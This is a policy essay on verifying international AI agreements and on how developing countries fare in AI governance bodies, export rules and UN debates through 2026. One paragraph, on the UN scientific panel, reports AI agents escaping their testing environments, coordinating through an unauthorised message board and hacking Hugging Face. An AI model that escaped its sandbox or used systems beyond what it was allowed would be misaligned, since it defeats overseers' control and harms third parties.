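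Baker and colleagues agree that every state hosting large-scale compute has to take part, because it could misuse the chips or rent them to others. One of their suggestions is to use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. Scher and Thiergart also favour physically concentrating the hardware, since fewer governments would then have to agree. They point out that people elsewhere could still use the chips through cloud services.

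Concentrating chips in fewer countries would make inspection cheaper, but the countries asked not to host them would become more dependent on those that do. Stauffacher (2026) reports in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A government may therefore have a security reason as well as an economic one for wanting computers on its own soil. Supporters of concentration should take this risk into account, and could reduce it by guaranteeing access to computing in several regions.

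A state could become able to train more capable AI without importing any hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by two-thirds each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would then need about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 120 after four, using the same type of chip and taking the same time. A country with 3,000 chips would have enough within two years.

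Whether this country then needs closer supervision depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is a fixed capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, the amount of computing that inspectors must watch for keeps falling, so they must cover more countries. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could permanently prevent such a capability from spreading, and suggest using verification to gain time to prepare defences. If members worry only about the most advanced systems at any given time, the amount can rise as those systems grow, and inspectors can concentrate on far fewer countries.

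Proposals differ widely in how many countries they would affect. Stauffacher would impose binding duties only on systems that were trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. Almost no country would have such a system. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university in a country with no AI industry could own enough to need supervision. The stricter rule would guard better against small clusters, but many more governments would have a reason to ask for help.

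Counting chips cannot cover every route to a dangerous AI system. Abungu and colleagues note that people in developing countries could also adapt powerful, openly released models, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. A state with no large data centre could therefore still need rules for AI developers, even though it had few chips to inspect.

### Certifying whole countries

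The International AI Organization proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* would explicitly test each country's capacity before certifying it. It would examine whether the country had adopted the international standards in law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably assess the laws' results as well as their content, as the FATF does. One suggested set of standards would require licences for training models using more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

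Certified countries could refuse AI products from an uncertified country and stop selling it chips. In a stronger version, each country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before the organization certified it. The restrictions would then apply automatically, so members would not need the political will to punish each newcomer that fell short. But a poor country might have to stop this trade with an uncertified neighbour to keep its own certificate.

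The proposal describes the import rule in two ways, and the difference could matter a great deal to poor countries. The broader version requires every jurisdiction in a product's supply chain to have a certificate, while the narrower one requires this only of the country where the AI was trained. Suppose Kenya is uncertified, the United States is certified, and a Kenyan company sells accounting software built on an American model. The company loses its customers only under the broader version, but it does so even if Kenya has no data centre that needs a licence.

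*International Governance of Civilian AI* addresses the likely objection that smaller states could not build the necessary regulators. The organization could monitor companies for any state that asked, while the state supplied the legal penalties. This would spare the state the expense of setting up a technical agency and updating it as standards changed. Aviation provides a precedent for practical help. After an international safety audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there.

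Monitoring on a state's behalf is a good answer to a shortage of technical staff. It does less for a country whose courts cannot make a powerful company pay a fine, since the organization would still judge that country's enforcement. The proposal also lists this monitoring as optional. If founders introduced the trade restrictions without it, small states would face the test without the help they need to pass. It would be fairer to delay the restrictions until the monitoring service was working.

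States with leading AI companies would mostly supervise those companies themselves, because an international monitor could learn technical secrets and carry them to a rival. That concern is serious, but small countries might then host foreign monitors while national regulators supervised the most dangerous work and the international organization checked only those regulators. If engineers can build the confidential inspection tools that Baker and colleagues describe, this reason for treating the two groups differently will become much weaker.

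The proposal would also give states without frontier AI seats on the organization's board, alongside leading AI states, technical experts and civil society. But one option it includes is to give the most advanced states a greater say, as on the IAEA board, which reserves places for countries advanced in nuclear technology. A seat would let a smaller state see draft standards early and object to them, but it could block a standard only if the voting rules gave its group enough weight, and the proposal leaves those rules open.

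A small group of countries could start alone and admit others later. This may be the only way to begin soon, and the founders could learn from their mistakes before the rules applied more widely. According to the proposal, the possibility of a smaller agreement would also make a broad one easier to reach. But this resembles the pressure Gruber described, because countries that dislike the standards may join to avoid losing their markets. One drawback acknowledged in the proposal is that a club of aligned countries would have less legitimacy and outsiders would be less likely to follow its standards. Founders could partly correct this by making the first standards expire after a few years unless the wider membership approved them.

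Even with these changes, a full test of regulatory capacity suits only countries that have a data centre above the licensing limit. These countries should show that somebody can supervise it. Other countries have nothing to license, so their certificates could be based on a declaration and the inspectors' right to visit.

### Trusting someone else's verdict

A state could pass every check and still be unable to judge whether other states had. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on states with stronger ones. If the United States and China both belonged to an agreement, a third country might trust each to watch the other, because each would be serving its own interests by doing so.

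This works best while the two powers are suspicious of each other and willing to speak publicly. It gives a third country little protection if the two agree to ignore each other's minor violations, or if both accuse that country. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, these two governments would also judge compliance, at least at first.

A shared inspectorate would reduce this dependence but not end it. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and an international body would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from states while keeping its own ability to evaluate it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* recommends similar procedures for AI, with access restricted to a few staff. It also suggests that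 a leading state could sometimes recommend a safety standard without revealing the technical reasons for it. Other members would then have to decide whether to adopt a rule they could not evaluate.

The test-ban organisation sends its raw readings to any signatory with access. AI inspectors could not simply do the same, because the records of a training run may include the model itself, whereas earthquake recordings reveal few secrets. Some of the tools that Baker and colleagues propose would therefore examine confidential data and release only a small result, perhaps just whether the company complied. Even members with excellent laboratories might receive only this result, though they could compare it with their own intelligence.

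Smaller states could still examine the tools that produced the result. Baker and colleagues recommend open designs for monitoring devices, which all parties could check for hidden functions. A government would need a few computer security specialists to do this, and could share them with its neighbours. Smaller states could also take part in the inspections. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries to conduct interviews, and Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of building a trusted data centre in a neutral country to check AI work.

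Stauffacher observes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator and too few resources to help set standards. He recommends permanent funding for their participation and for training in skills such as testing models. An agreement can admit these countries before their staff have finished learning these skills. But a government accused of hiding a training run would need its own experts immediately, because without them it could not tell a faulty sensor from a real violation by a company on its territory.

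## AI arrangements and UN debates: who is inside and what governments say

Governments began forming groups on AI long before inspectors had any tools for it. Some of these groups discuss principles and others test models, while a short-lived American rule would have limited how many chips most countries could buy. None of these arrangements verifies an international agreement, so they cannot show whether an entry test would work. But in most cases someone chose which states to include, and those choices are evidence of whether technical capacity, alliances or simply a government's willingness to join matters in practice.

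### The 118 countries

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted how many countries took part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 group of large economies, the declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, a statement by G7 ministers, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

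The first figure means less than it seems to, because the list included a G7 statement and only the G7's seven member countries could have taken part in everything. The second figure, 61% of the UN's 193 member states, would have been the same without the G7, because all its members also belonged to other groups on the list.

These countries were not kept out for failing a technical test. The hosts of the Bletchley and Seoul summits chose their guests, and the G7 and G20 chose their members decades ago for reasons unrelated to AI. The OECD lets non-members adopt its AI principles, as Egypt and Peru did, so some of the missing governments may never have asked. The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty. A state that did not help to draft it can join only by invitation and with the consent of every existing party, so a country with excellent laboratories could be refused for purely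 political reasons.

A count made today would depend heavily on which bodies it included. Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, so none is now outside every forum. Pakistan, Laos, Tanzania and Togo, which were in none of the seven initiatives, have signed the founding agreement of a new organisation in Shanghai. Joining these new bodies does not give those four countries a seat in the G7 or a say in what the United States sells.

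### The network of testing institutes

The group with the best technical reason for an entry test is the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

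The network's founding mission statement set no minimum for staff, equipment or results. Kenya joined without anything comparable to the British institute, which grew out of a task force with £100 million to spend, and still proved useful. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. An institute in London can rent more computers far more easily than it can find people who recognise a dangerous answer in Kiswahili, so an entry requirement based on equipment would not have measured what Kenya could contribute.

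Technical capacity doesn't explain who was missing either. China trains some of the world's best models and has many researchers able to examine them, but it was not a founder. Neither was India, which announced its own institute two months after the first meeting. The founders were the United States, which convened the meeting, and governments on good terms with it.

The network has a good reason to be selective about members. Institutes that test whether a model can be made to help with a biological weapon will sometimes find a way to do it, and they cannot share that with just anyone. This justifies asking whether a government can be trusted with secrets, which is a different question from whether it has competent testers. If the network ever publishes admission rules, it would be better to assess the two separately.

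### Chips for allies

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration divided countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy them with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries fell in between. According to the White House fact sheet on the rule, ordinary buyers in each of these countries could together import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips, and a government could double the limit by signing an agreement to align its policies with American aims on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

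The rule did contain a technical test, but it applied to companies. An operator that met American security standards could apply for a special status that allowed it up to 320,000 chips over two years. Its headquarters could be in any country outside the embargoed group, so a firm in a middle country could get better treatment by meeting the standards.

Its government had no such route into the top group, because the rule listed the eighteen countries by name. American officials said these countries had measures against the diversion of sensitive technology and shared American security interests. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were nevertheless in the middle group. Poland applies the same European Union regulation on exports of sensitive technology as Germany, which was in the top group. Each country enforces the regulation separately, so the United States may have had grounds for trusting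 German customs officers more than Polish ones, but it gave Poland no comparison showing where it fell short. The rule does poorly on the trade-law questions set out earlier.

The limit would hardly have mattered to the poorest countries. Nobody was planning to put 50,000 advanced chips in Malawi, for example, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it. It would have constrained middle-income and rich countries with plans for large data centres, such as India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect, so the offer of more chips in return for better controls was never tested.

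### Trusted partners for the strongest models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic blocked foreign nationals from its two most capable models on a directive from the US Commerce Department, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The stated reason was national security. Because the rule was based on nationality, it excluded citizens of US allies such as Germany as completely as citizens of poorer states such as Malawi.

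At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian, France, representatives of several countries raised the matter with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported, citing three diplomatic sources, that they discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. One source told the agency that a partner could be a country or a company, according to The Jerusalem Post. Supporters argued that G7 countries could use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)).

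President Emmanuel Macron of France planned to press for European access and met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). On the last day of the summit, company founders and chief executives joined a working session of G7 leaders for the first time, according to the G7 Research Group (2026), a university team that follows the summits. The session covered access to the strongest models and cooperation against the threats they pose. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how such models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The partners scheme was still under discussion (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)).

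Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, which seems right. Accounts of the talks describe who wanted access and why, but they mention no technical standard that a partner would have to meet. The presidents of Brazil and Kenya and the prime minister of India were also at Evian, but the discussion was about allies.

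A security standard would not have been hard to justify. A government that receives a model good at breaking into computers should be able to protect it from theft, and could show this by letting independent testers attack its systems. Singapore or Uruguay might pass such a test while a G7 government failed it. A capacity requirement would probably be fairer to non-members here than what the members seem to have had in mind, because a country can improve its security much faster than it can build a long alliance with the United States.

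### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built its own organisation on nearly the opposite principle. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Guterres attended. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Ishaq Dar, the minister who signed for Pakistan, warned the Security Council about gatekeeping two months later.

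More countries signed within weeks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed on 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia and Tanzania on the same day and Dominica the day before, bringing the total to 37. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that in November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, put the number of founding members at 38.

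Signing is only the first step. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)), and Guo said China was the first country to do so. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026) reports that Russia's government accepted it on 18 November. Guo spoke of getting the organisation into operation as something still to be done.

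The official descriptions of WAICO contain no technical condition for joining. When China announced the plan in 2025, the senior diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said that any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* likewise calls it open to all sovereign states, and Guo said in November that China hoped more would join. The list of signatories is consistent with these statements. It includes Sudan, which signed in the fourth year of a civil war, when its ministries would almost certainly have failed an examination.

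The descriptions also include nothing for inspectors to check. The foreign ministry summarises the aims as international cooperation, global governance, and developing AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. A body that coordinates communications among former Soviet states lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)). Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research and fairer access to the technology. None of these aims or functions limits what a member may train. These are summaries, and the articles of the agreement could still contain a duty to report or a condition for later members, but it would be odd for the founders to leave an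 inspection system out of every public account.

Willingness to join therefore seems to have determined which countries got in, although a government's relations with Beijing must have affected whether it wanted to join. The list includes several of China's close partners, but also Brazil, Indonesia and Georgia.

Open entry has few drawbacks for WAICO's founders, because a member whose data centres nobody can inspect does no harm to a body that trains officials and coordinates technical standards. Downs and colleagues would expect an agreement that requires so little of its members to be able to admit almost anyone. WAICO is a counterexample to the complaint that AI clubs are closed, but it is weak evidence that an agreement restricting dangerous training could be equally open.

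It is also unclear how much say the small members will have. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and ratified first. The 38 members may have equal votes on standards, or a council may decide for them. Harmonised standards can become conditions of trade, as food-safety standards did. A state that joins to escape American gatekeeping should therefore look closely at who drafts the standards.

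The most harmful exclusions in these arrangements came from Washington and were based on alliance or nationality. A poor country would have gained nothing from keeping a perfect register of its chips under the 2025 export groups or the 2026 suspension. So far, AI arrangements have involved much more open favouritism than exclusion disguised as a technical requirement. A future verification test could still be harmful, because the same governments might write it.

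### What the Group of 77 and China asked for

The Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, usually speaks together with China. Uruguay's delegation delivered the G77 statement at the Geneva dialogue. *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and measures the dialogue's success by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships.

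The group makes four requests. It wants help with building capacity to become a permanent part of international cooperation and to extend beyond occasional training courses to universities, research centres and regulators. It wants voluntary financing to pay for this. It also wants the dialogue to turn policy discussions into practical projects, and UN bodies to work together better.

The G77 also says in the statement that AI governance will fail if only the most technologically advanced shape it. It calls the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum, and asks for respect for sovereignty and "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own policies. The bloc is therefore asking for money, a voice and freedom from restriction together. This is normal for a text that well over a hundred governments have to accept, but it makes it hard to tell which of the three any one member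 would give up for the others.

On safety, the group accepts transparency, accountability and human oversight, but adds that concrete support must accompany these principles so that all countries can implement them. This is the closest it comes to addressing entry requirements. Without rejecting standards, the group asks the states that want them to help pay for meeting them. Several older agreements worked this way.

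The request is weaker because contributions would be voluntary, and governments that can withdraw at any time are an uncertain source of funding for a regulator's salaries. The Montreal Protocol's fund worked because rich members contributed on an agreed scale, whereas customs reformers who depended on individual donors often had to wait. The Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI in 2024, and in New Delhi in February 2026 Guterres named a target of $3 billion. That is two-thirds of what the ozone fund has granted in more than three decades, so the sum would be substantial if the target is met.

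A fund's spending priorities matter as much as its size. The G77's statement lists gaps in computing power, data, energy, research, institutions and skilled people. Computers and universities may do more for a country's economy than a regulator would, and a government could reasonably put them first. But they do little for verification, and if a grant puts several thousand advanced chips in a country without a regulator, the chips will need inspecting and no domestic body will supervise them. The fund could avoid this by including a chip register and a contract with a shared inspectorate in any large grant of hardware, which would cost little compared with the chips.

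UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarizes four areas of emerging agreement identified by the dialogue's chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that persistent divides in computing, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and that closing them takes sustained investment. The third is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter throughout. The fourth is that no single government or company can govern AI alone.

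On that last point, the chairs call the UN "a distinctive convening platform". This is much less than the G77 wanted, because a place to meet need not have votes, money or inspectors. The points of agreement include investment, with no amount or payer specified, but not verification.

### Shared science without inspectors

The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The panel could help states that lack their own experts, much as the shared seismic network helps governments without seismologists.

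The G77 cited the panel's preliminary report as scientific confirmation that computing power, models and expertise are highly concentrated, a point developing countries had been making for years. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described in September how a group of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Diplomats from countries with no AI specialists could read this account before the Security Council met.

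But the panel has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. It can explain an incident that somebody has disclosed, though it can learn little more than anyone else about one that a company or government keeps secret. A UN inspectorate would need powers that the founding resolution does not give the panel, and the panel's broad membership does not show that states would grant them.

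### The September speeches

In the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Jahangir and Hendrix collected what governments outside the West and China said there and in the Security Council. The table sorts most of these statements, and one joint appeal, by their main request, though several governments made more than one.

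| Main request | Government | What it wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A say in the rules | Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
| | South Africa | An African stake in making the rules |
| Money and technology | DR Congo | A capacity-building fund |
| | Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| | South Korea | A global AI hub, so that no country misses the basic benefits |
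| Freedom from restriction | India | Each nation's right to develop its own models |
| | Nigeria | No surrender of its technological future to "paranoia" |
| | Argentina | No regulation in advance |
| Stronger oversight | Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |
| | Finland and Norway | Testing before release and independent evaluation |

Pakistan does not fit in any one row, because Dar warned about gatekeeping but did not reject a slowdown. That puts him closer to Finland than to Argentina. A government with this view might accept fairly strict limits if they also bound the states that already have the technology, but it would have good reason to refuse a limit that froze the present ranking of states.

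Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but gave equal attention to health care, farming and education. For a country with many urgent needs and no frontier laboratory, most of the catastrophes seem more remote than the benefits. Nigeria signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious harm from advanced models, so its dislike of a safety-first agenda in 2026 does not show that it would reject every safety rule, particularly one that applied only to companies training the largest systems.

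India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models and way of deploying them. He did not say that India would refuse inspection, though his remarks could be heard that way because India has long complained of discrimination in nuclear rules. A country can develop its own models and still let inspectors see how many chips it used. A conflict would arise if an agreement capped the size of training runs while India was still catching up.

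The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals, and South Africa's foreign minister made a similar connection. Both were reminding richer states that Africa has something they need. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and it suspended exports for several months in 2025 to raise the price. If Gruber is right that founders dictate terms when they can go ahead alone, states that supply something the founders cannot easily replace have reason to mention it. Cobalt gives them limited bargaining power in talks on AI, though. Most of it goes into batteries and a data centre needs relatively little, so withholding it would hurt carmakers long before it stopped AI training. Chinese companies also own many of the Congolese mines.

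These differences make it hard to speak of a single Southern position. South Africa and Barbados want to help write rules, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, would rather governments not write them in advance. Brazil belongs to WAICO but was also a guest at a G7 summit where members discussed access to American models. Poverty is not the main dividing line either, since Nigeria and Bangladesh are both lower-middle-income countries but chose quite different themes.

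Speeches like these are better evidence of what a government wants to be heard asking for than of what it would do. A leader can call for a convention without intending to admit inspectors, or denounce paranoia and still sign a modest treaty the following year. Speakers have only a few minutes and are also addressing an audience at home, and they may never have considered a subject they leave out. When a government has also signed or paid for something, as Pakistan did in Shanghai, that deserves more weight than the wording of its speech.

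### Stronger oversight, and who would draft it

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of a possible international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported the call at the start. The effect on poor states depends largely on who must provide the independent evaluation. Requiring each country to have its own evaluators would create an entry requirement that few could meet, but if a shared laboratory were enough, a small government could support the call without hiring anyone.

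Britain has gone a little further towards an actual text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global principles and standards. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

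The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Burundi and Malawi would be represented only through the African Union, and Haiti, which belongs to neither union, would not be represented. The choice of forum is defensible, since the G20 includes both the United States and China and is small enough to finish a text within a year. But if its members agree on standards and then offer them to everyone else, the result will be what Drezner calls club standards, and Mottley's complaint will apply word for word. Britain could reduce the problem by bringing a draft to the second UN dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, while there is still time to change it.

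The United States is the largest obstacle to a global agreement on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States thus objects in principle to an international authority, whatever its membership. It has most of the world's AI hardware, so an agreement that admitted every poor state but left out the United States would have very little to verify. The United States does cooperate with partners it chooses. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and those two governments are best able to check on each other.

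China's public position is friendlier to the majority. According to Cao and Sun, Guo spoke of a just and reasonable system of global governance, and of practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. This is closer to what the G77 asked for in Geneva than anything from Washington. It also serves China's interest in finding customers for its models and partners for its standards. A poor government can accept training without deciding how much self-interest lies behind it. It should care more about whether China, the other state with a great deal of AI hardware, would open its own data centres to inspectors, and praise for inclusive governance doesn't commit China to that.

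### Objections to a verification test

In the 2026 statements described here, neither the G77 nor any of the leaders objected to a verification test as a condition of entry. The G77's text does not mention verification. Barbados and South Africa complained about who writes the rules, and Pakistan about control of access. India and Nigeria defended their freedom to develop the technology. Some government may have objected to such a test in another meeting.

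The simplest explanation is that no government has proposed such a test to them. The proposals for certifying whole jurisdictions come from researchers, and ministers rarely respond to research papers in UN speeches. The critics' charge that verification requirements are a disguised barrier is therefore a prediction based on how rich states have behaved in finance, trade and nuclear supply, and it may well prove accurate.

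Developing countries' silence on entry tests does not show that they consent. They objected when a comparable demand was made in the nuclear field, where the Non-Aligned Movement insisted that stronger inspection stay voluntary. Governments that have just asked for policy space would probably scrutinize a clause that let foreigners judge their regulators. None of them has promised to accept inspection in exchange for the money and technology they want, although some might if an offer were specific enough.

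The Manchester Compact may be the first test of whether governments will accept independent checks. These could mean that outsiders examine the few companies training the most powerful models, which most governments in the South would have little reason to oppose. They could also mean that every country must have an approved testing institute before its companies may sell abroad. British officials will have to choose the wording in 2027, and governments can then accept or refuse it.
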